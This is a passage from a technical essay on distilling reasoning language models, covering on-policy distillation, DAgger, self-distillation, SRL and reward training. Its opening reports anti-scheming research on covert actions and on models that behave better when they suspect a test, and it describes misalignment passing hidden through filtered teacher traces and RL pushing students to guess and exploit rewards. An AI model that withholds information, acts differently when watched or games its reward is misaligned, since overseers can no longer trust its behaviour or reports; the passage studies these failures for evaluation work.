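The best-known failure rates come from a later use of the method to reduce scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* measures scheming by the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against such behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, o3's rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13.0% to 0.4%.

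According to The Decoder, that training combined SFT with RL, so the thirtyfold drop can't be attributed to the traces alone. A laboratory that copies only the SFT stage has no reason to expect the same rate. The remaining rate of 0.4% is about 40 covert actions in 10,000 situations like those in the tests. The tests put models under unusual pressure, so everyday rates may be quite different.

The measured rate of misbehaviour may also be too low. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) cautions that models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could misbehave more often in real use, and sampling more answers to the same tests wouldn't reveal this. An evaluator would have to vary how realistic the situations are and check whether the rate changes.

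### Traits that the traces don't show

A student might fail to learn a behaviour that is missing from the traces, but it can also acquire a trait of its teacher from data in which nobody can find that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 nano was instructed to love owls and then wrote lists of numbers. Any output that was not a plain list was discarded, and an unmodified copy of the same model was fine-tuned on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

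In a further experiment, Cloud and colleagues used reasoning traces from a teacher model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions in which a judge model found no sign of misalignment. Students trained on these solutions still gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students of a normal teacher almost never did.

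The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher and student share a starting point, and the teacher has taken one small gradient step from it. Then one small step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's step, whatever the outputs are about.

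The argument is short for SFT. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \epsilon\Delta$ the teacher's, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the teacher's change and $\epsilon$ is small. For any text $y$, let $s(y)$ be the gradient of $\log q_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$, which is the direction in which training on $y$ pushes the student. The teacher's change has altered the probability of each text slightly:

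$$p_T(y \mid x) \approx q_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\,\big(1 + \epsilon\, s(y)\cdot\Delta\big)$$

Under the starting model, the average of $s(y)$ is zero. Under the teacher, the average push in the direction $\Delta$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[s(y)\cdot\Delta\big] \approx \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_{\theta_0}}\big[(s(y)\cdot\Delta)^2\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The result is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. Training on texts that the teacher's change made more likely pushes the student towards that change, even if the texts are lists of numbers.

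Removing suspicious texts doesn't reverse the effect. The extra push, relative to training a student on the starting model's own texts after the same filter, is $\epsilon$ times the variance of $s(y)\cdot\Delta$ among the remaining texts, which is also never negative. A filter can make the push smaller or larger, depending on which texts it removes. If the student has a different base model, the same direction in its weights has no particular meaning, so the argument gives no reason to expect a trait to transfer.

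The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is. The push is zero if the teacher's change doesn't affect the texts' probabilities, and real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, too many for the approximation to hold. The evidence that the effect can matter in practice therefore comes from the experiments.

DeepSeek's small students are at less risk from this mechanism because they started from Qwen and Llama models. The risk is greater when a lab trains a fresh copy of its own base model on traces from an earlier version, as DeepSeek did while developing R1, or uses one model as both teacher and student in deliberative alignment.

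A company test in July 2026 found no transfer of censorship between different base models. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which avoids topics that are politically sensitive in China. They paired each sensitive question with a similar one about another country. For example, they paired the Great Leap Forward famine with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The table shows the average difference within pairs on 76 political topics. Positive numbers mean more censorship on China.

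| Model | Difference |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | +45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | +0.43 |
| Trained on its own corrected reasoning | +0.26 |
| Trained on the teacher's reasoning | −1.39 |

Across these pairs and another 76 about economic events, the teacher's difference was +32.02. The student's was +2.58, slightly lower than the untrained model's +3.94.

The test is good evidence against a large transfer of censorship in this setting, but it could have missed a change of a few points. The authors' company, CTGT, offers models trained this way, so it has an interest in showing they are free of the teacher's censorship. The result is consistent with Cloud and colleagues' findings, since the teacher and student had different base models and the training data was about finance, but it doesn't show that a student built on DeepSeek's own base model would be equally unaffected.

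To test for hidden transfer, a laboratory can train two copies of the student, one on the teacher's traces and the other on traces from a version of the teacher without the trait. The problems, filters and number of training steps should be the same for both. If only the first copy shows the trait more often after training, the teacher's traces caused the increase, even if a search of them finds no sign of the trait.

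## Closing the gaps with teacher feedback or a reward

Once tests show where a student falls short, its developers can train it on more of the teacher's traces, have the teacher score the student's own attempts, or reward the student for right answers. New traces can supply missing examples, but they only train the student to continue text the teacher wrote. Teacher scores and rewards apply to text the student wrote, so they can correct the mistakes it makes.

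### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", for problems like the cloned driver that drifts towards the edge of the road. It works in rounds:

1. Train the student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, and retrain the student on all of it.
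5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the version that does best on new tests.

For a language model, the states are prefixes. A student that drops a minus sign and carries on may never have seen during SFT how to recover. With DAgger, the teacher labels each point in the flawed text with the token it would write next, which might be "Wait" soon after the error. A teacher model can label a whole attempt in a single pass, whereas a human driver has to label states one at a time.

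Foster and colleagues proved that such queries don't help in general, so the benefit depends on the task. It should be largest when the student often strays and the expert can get it back on course in a few steps.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation follows the same idea but replaces the expert's answers with scores. The version that Lu published with the company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025 repeats four steps:

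1. The student attempts a problem several times, and the software records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads each attempt and computes the probability it would have given the same tokens.
3. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. An RL update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

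If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −4.1. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.4. A 5,000-token attempt gets 5,000 scores, compared with one from ordinary RL. With the sign reversed, the total score of an attempt averages to the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, p_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

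In one of Lu's examples, a 4B student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of argument. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

The method requires a teacher that can report probabilities for text it didn't write, so it doesn't work with an interface that returns only new text. The student and teacher must also divide text into the same tokens.

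### Why reverse KL drops rare methods

Forward and reverse KL differ in how they treat a student that can't copy its teacher exactly.

Suppose the teacher uses method A in 90% of its traces and method B in 10%. The student is good at A but makes a particular error in half its attempts at B, and the teacher makes that error only once in a million traces.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
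| Uses B 10% of the time, half of them with the error | 0.07 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Never uses B | infinite | 0.11 nats |

SFT minimises forward KL, so the student still attempts B 10% of the time, and some of those attempts contain errors. On-policy distillation minimises reverse KL, which heavily penalises text that the teacher would hardly ever write. The student with the lowest reverse KL makes fewer errors than the SFT student, but it has almost lost the teacher's method B, which it uses in only about one trace in 1,400.

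Training with reverse KL is also a slow way to teach a method the student rarely uses. Suppose that at some prefix the teacher writes "invert" with probability 0.1 and the student with probability 0.0001. In forward KL, the gradient that raises the student's score for "invert" is the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.1. In reverse KL, the gradient is multiplied by the student's probability and comes to about 0.0007, roughly 140 times weaker. Lu therefore recommends starting with SFT, so that the student has some probability of writing what the teacher writes, and then using on-policy distillation.

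### Accuracy and cost

Lu tested the method on an 8B Qwen3 base model. After SFT on traces for 400,000 problems, the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 training steps, with four attempts at each of about 77,000 problems. The table compares the computation used for distillation with an estimate for reaching 70% by SFT alone, in units of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations.

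| From 60% to 70% | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on about 2 million problems (estimated) | 340 | 150 |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 | 8.2 |

On-policy distillation takes about one-ninth as much compute as SFT if the SFT traces already exist, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher still has to generate them. However, Lu did not train the SFT model to 70%, but extrapolated the compute it would need from the trend up to 400,000 problems. The methods also used different teachers, with QwQ-32B generating the SFT traces and Qwen3-8B providing the scores.

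The Qwen3 Technical Report compares on-policy distillation with RL. Starting from an SFT student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. These hours don't include training the teacher. In another of Lu's experiments, RL took 70 steps to improve a base model, and distilling the improved model back into the base model took fewer than ten. Most of RL's computation goes into searching for a good strategy, which a student can copy without repeating the search.

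The method spread quickly. Meta used it for Muse Glimmer. The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 had also adopted it by April 2026, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). Li, Zuo and colleagues also found that the method can fail completely.

### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5B student with two different teachers. One was the same student after RL, and training with it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. The other was DeepSeek's 7B student, which was slightly better at mathematics, but training with it produced no improvement.

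They then reversed the first experiment, using the RL-trained model as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student's score fell almost exactly to its level before RL. With the 7B model as the teacher, it fell to about the same level, even though that teacher scored higher than the student.

Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's habits of reasoning, whether or not those habits raise its accuracy. A useful teacher must reason similarly to the student and know something the student's training didn't include. The 1.5B and 7B models had trained on the same traces, so the larger one may have had little new to teach the smaller one. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the 7B model's average scores distinguished right attempts from wrong ones as well as the successful teacher's did, and training didn't use that information.

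When the two models reason differently, the proposed remedy is to start with SFT on the teacher's traces. A 1.7B base model that trained on 200,000 responses from a 4B teacher before on-policy distillation performed much better than one that went straight to distillation. The second model had much less training overall, so some of the difference may come from the SFT itself. Writing the problems in the format used in the teacher's training also helped, as did using the same problems. But reusing those problems made the student's text less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in others.

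### Scores on prefixes the teacher would never write

A teacher can also give poor guidance because the text is unfamiliar to it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to continue from unfamiliar prefixes, as the student does after SFT.

Li and colleagues measured the effect by letting the teacher take over the student's attempts at different points. The teacher's success rate was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. The study used only attempts longer than 16,000 tokens, which are more likely to have gone wrong, so the teacher's advantage may shrink more slowly on typical attempts.

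The remedy proposed by Wang and colleagues, MOTAB, has the teacher step in before the text has gone too far wrong:

1. The student writes one reasoning step at a time, and the teacher computes how probable it finds each one.
2. If the probability falls below a threshold, the student stops. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is unsure what comes next.
3. The software goes back to the step where the probability dropped most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it.
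4. The training text keeps the student's flawed steps, adds a word such as "However", and then gives the teacher's correction.

SFT on this text shows the student how to recover from its own errors, while the teacher writes only from sound prefixes. With Qwen3-32B as teacher, a 4B student scored 34.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 21.3% after ordinary SFT and at most 27.5% with an earlier method that replaces individual steps. Without the return to an earlier step, the score was 30.8%. In the one direct comparison with on-policy distillation, a 1.7B student scored about the same after MOTAB (33.8%) as after on-policy distillation (32.9%). MOTAB's main advantages are that it needs less memory and works when the teacher and student use different tokenizers.

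Poor early attempts can also make training unstable. Some versions of on-policy distillation use forward KL on the student's prefixes, and the gradient can become enormous when the student gives almost no probability to a token the teacher prefers. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, replace the teacher's distribution with a target between the two models:

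$$Q(k) \propto p_T(k)\; q_\theta(k)^{\beta}$$

A token gets a high target probability only if both the teacher and the student give it a high probability. During training, $\beta$ falls to zero, so the target gradually becomes the teacher's distribution. Accuracy on GSM8K was 39.9% with this method, compared with 35.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation. If $\beta$ stayed at 0.5, the student would learn the square of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled, which would make rare choices much rarer. Anyone who wants to keep rare behaviour should therefore check that $\beta$ reaches zero.

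### Early tokens teach more than late ones

Because the teacher's guidance gets worse as the student's attempt goes on, its scores near the start are more useful. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a 0.6B student on the scores for only part of each attempt. Training on the first 30% of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30% produced almost no improvement.

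The paper's remedy gives each token a weight based on how much the two models have disagreed so far. If $a_k$ is the score of token $k$, the weight at position $t$ is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t} |a_k|}{\sum_{k<L} |a_k|}$$

where $L$ is the last position. The weight starts at 1 and falls to 0. If 40% of the attempt's total disagreement comes before some token, that token has a weight of 0.6.

The weights mostly make training faster. With a 30B teacher, a 4B student scored 49.3% on AIME 2025 after ten steps with the weights and 42.4% without them. By the end of training, the lead had shrunk to 1.7 points.

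A simpler option is to stop each attempt early. Li and colleagues got their best results with attempts of at most 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run. At 15,000, the instability began at the ends of attempts and spread to earlier tokens. But neither weighting nor shorter attempts gives the student much feedback on the end of a long trace, so neither will fix mistakes the student makes there.

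### Self-distillation

A model can also act as its own teacher. One copy attempts the problem, and another copy that has read a worked solution scores the attempt. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, found that 62.0% of a 1.7B model's training attempts and 64.4% of a 4B model's hit the length limit without giving an answer. The model can't learn how to finish a solution from these attempts. The limit was only 1,024 tokens, so a higher limit might have avoided much of the problem.

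The scores on failed attempts also depend on information that the student won't have when it is used. When Hossain and colleagues cut off the 1.7B model's failed attempts partway through, the copy with the solution reached the right answer 77% of the time and the copy without it 37%. On successful attempts, the figures were 99% and 95%. At best, the student learns the average of what the teacher would write across the solutions the teacher might have read. If similar-looking problems call for induction half the time and contradiction the other half, the student learns to choose between them at random.

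The proposed remedy, OASIS, samples eight attempts at each problem and trains only on the shortest correct one, skipping problems with no correct attempt. It gives the teacher another of the student's attempts, usually a wrong one, instead of the worked solution, so the method needs only each problem's final answer. The table shows average scores on three mathematics contests.

| Model | Before training | Self-distillation | OASIS |
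|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| 4B | 59.9% | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| 8B | 62.6% | 62.8% | 65.8% |

OASIS generated about 16 times as much text as ordinary self-distillation to get these results. When ordinary self-distillation trained on four times as many problems, it reached 63.6% with the 4B model and 64.8% with the 8B model. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from less training. OASIS also works around the length problem but doesn't solve it, since about 60% of its attempts still hit the limit.

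Self-distillation can make a model worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested it on five reasoning models and found that accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms. The loss grew with the amount of information hidden from the student. Distillation from a teacher that had no such information improved the models, so that kind of teacher is the safer choice where one exists.

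### What a reward adds

A reward can measure whether an answer is right, while a teacher's scores measure how closely the student agrees with the teacher. Training on a reward can therefore correct errors that the student and teacher share, and it can make the student better than its teacher. It also doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities.

RL usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $q_0$. With a reward $r$ and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the reverse KL divergence from $q_0$, the best possible policy is

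$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto q_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\lambda}$. The table shows the result for a factor of 1,000, along with the chance that at least one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds.

| Success rate before RL | Groups of 16 with a success | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99% |
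| 1% | 15% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

RL therefore depends on coverage, and a student that never succeeds stays at zero however strong the reward is. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could in principle reach a 50% success rate, but more than 98% of its groups of attempts contain no success, so they give RL nothing to reinforce.

### Using expert solutions when every attempt fails

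If the student never solves a problem, an expert's worked solution can replace the missing successful attempt. But plain SFT on a small set of such solutions often makes the student worse. Deng and colleagues found this too, so they devised an alternative, Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL).

SRL breaks each expert solution into steps. The student sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between this step and the expert's,

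$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the two steps and $M$ is the length of the passages that match. Two steps of 50 characters with 30 in common score 0.6. The reward ignores the student's private reasoning, so the student doesn't have to imitate the expert's style of thought. Even if every attempt is wrong, some are closer to the expert's step than others, and RL can reinforce those.

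Deng and colleagues trained a 7B model on about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by R1. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on R1's reasoning | 16.6% |
| RL with a reward for the final answer | 24.5% |
| SRL | 27.6% |
| SRL, then RL | 28.3% |

SRL's advantage over RL is less certain than it looks. The individual scores listed for SRL average 26.9%, not the reported 27.6%. The averages also include single runs on tests of 30 problems, where one more right answer adds more than three points to that test's score. On the three contests with 32 attempts per problem, SRL averages 23.9% and RL 23.5%. The programming results are stronger. When given the files to repair, a 7B coding model fixed 5.8% of the problems in a software test before SRL and 14.8% after. Another team's SFT model, built from the same model, fixed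 8.4%, though it probably trained on different data.

SRL requires solutions that divide cleanly into steps and a student that already follows instructions well enough to produce sensible steps. Similarity to the expert's text is also a crude measure of quality, since a correct step that uses a different method may score lower than a wrong step that copies the expert's wording.

*Didactic to Constructive* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) starts from solutions written by human experts, which often skip steps that a human reader can fill in but a model can't. Its method, DAIL, gives each solution to a copy of the student, which writes it out in full. For models that produce long reasoning, the student proposes each token without seeing the solution, and the copy replaces any token to which it assigns too low a probability. The resulting text stays close to how the student writes but reaches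 the expert's solution.

A model that knows the next result may jump to it without a proper argument, and SFT would teach the student to do the same. DAIL therefore moves the student towards the copy that has read the whole solution and away from another copy that has read only a list of its intermediate results:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{results}})$$

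where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The subtraction penalises text that the second copy finds likely, which tends to be text that skips the argument.

Mendes and colleagues trained a 7B model on 417 old AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. DAIL improved pass@k on three harder or newer sets of problems, while SFT on the human solutions and RL on the training problems both lowered it. The RL models did well on the training problems but not on new ones, so they had probably overfitted to a few lucky successes. Across the models tested, DAIL improved pass@k by 10% to 25%. Most of that gain comes with many attempts per problem, so DAIL is most useful where software can check the answers or as preparation for RL.

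### When the student stops being an imitation

Training is imitation if its best possible result is the teacher's own policy. This is true of SFT on unfiltered traces and of on-policy distillation from a teacher that has no information hidden from the student. Keeping only correct traces changes the target to the teacher's behavior when it answers correctly. When RL rewards correct answers, the target depends on the teacher only through the model that RL starts from.

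The student may match the teacher poorly even before any reward is introduced. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, the student's divergence from the teacher on its own text fell by only about 20% during training, even though accuracy had levelled off by the end.

A reward can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Suppose the teacher answers "I don't know" to questions it can't solve, and the student has learned to do the same. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". RL will gradually train the student to guess instead, and a test of accuracy will show only an improvement.

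A penalty for moving away from the starting model gives limited protection against unintended changes. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence is below 0.0002 nats per trace, no behaviour's frequency can change by more than one percentage point. But raising a success rate from 10% to 90% takes a divergence of at least 1.76 nats, which allows the frequency of any other behaviour to change by up to 94 points under the same inequality. Most behaviours will change far less than that, but the penalty doesn't guarantee it.

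After RL, tests of how often the teacher refuses harmful requests, admits uncertainty or hides information no longer support claims about the student. This is a problem for anyone who chose the student because they trusted the teacher. An evaluator has to repeat the tests on the student, with enough samples to detect rare failures. Researchers who want to study the teacher through the student should use the version from before RL.

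Developers can sometimes restore behaviour that a model lost in training by using an earlier version of the model as a teacher. Lu trained an assistant on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original assistant on chat prompts raised the score to 83%, and the assistant kept its new knowledge. The prompts should cover only the behaviour to restore, because distillation can also undo later gains. When Li and colleagues used mathematics problems to distil an earlier version back into an RL-trained model, the model lost everything RL had added in mathematics.

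### Choosing a remedy

| Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is missing from the traces | New traces selected to contain it |
| The student continues well from the teacher's prefixes but not from its own | On-policy distillation, or corrections such as MOTAB's |
| The student sometimes succeeds, and software can check the answer | A reward |
| The student never succeeds, but expert solutions exist | SRL or DAIL, then a reward |
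| The teacher makes the same mistake | A reward, or solutions from another source |
| Later training has removed a behaviour | On-policy distillation from an earlier version |
| The student fails even with most of the solution in front of it | A larger student or a narrower task |

Collecting more traces is the best choice when the student must keep the teacher's rare behaviour at about the right frequency, because forward KL penalises the student for leaving anything out. It is also often the only choice with a closed teacher. More traces stop helping once accuracy levels off on problems that the traces already cover well.

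Teacher scores are better for a student that can produce the right steps but goes wrong partway through a solution. They work best within the first few thousand tokens and after some SFT. Before a long training run, a laboratory can have the teacher continue about 100 of the student's failed attempts from several points in each. If the teacher rarely reaches the right answer from those points, training on its scores probably won't enable the student to do so either.

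A reward is the right choice when accuracy matters more than resemblance to the teacher and the student already succeeds at least occasionally. Sixteen attempts at each of a few hundred problems will show whether it does. The reward has to measure what users want, because the student will learn to exploit any difference. If the student has to refuse, hedge or report problems as its teacher does, the developers should measure those behaviours before RL, set a limit on how far each may change, and stop the run if any behaviour exceeds its limit.
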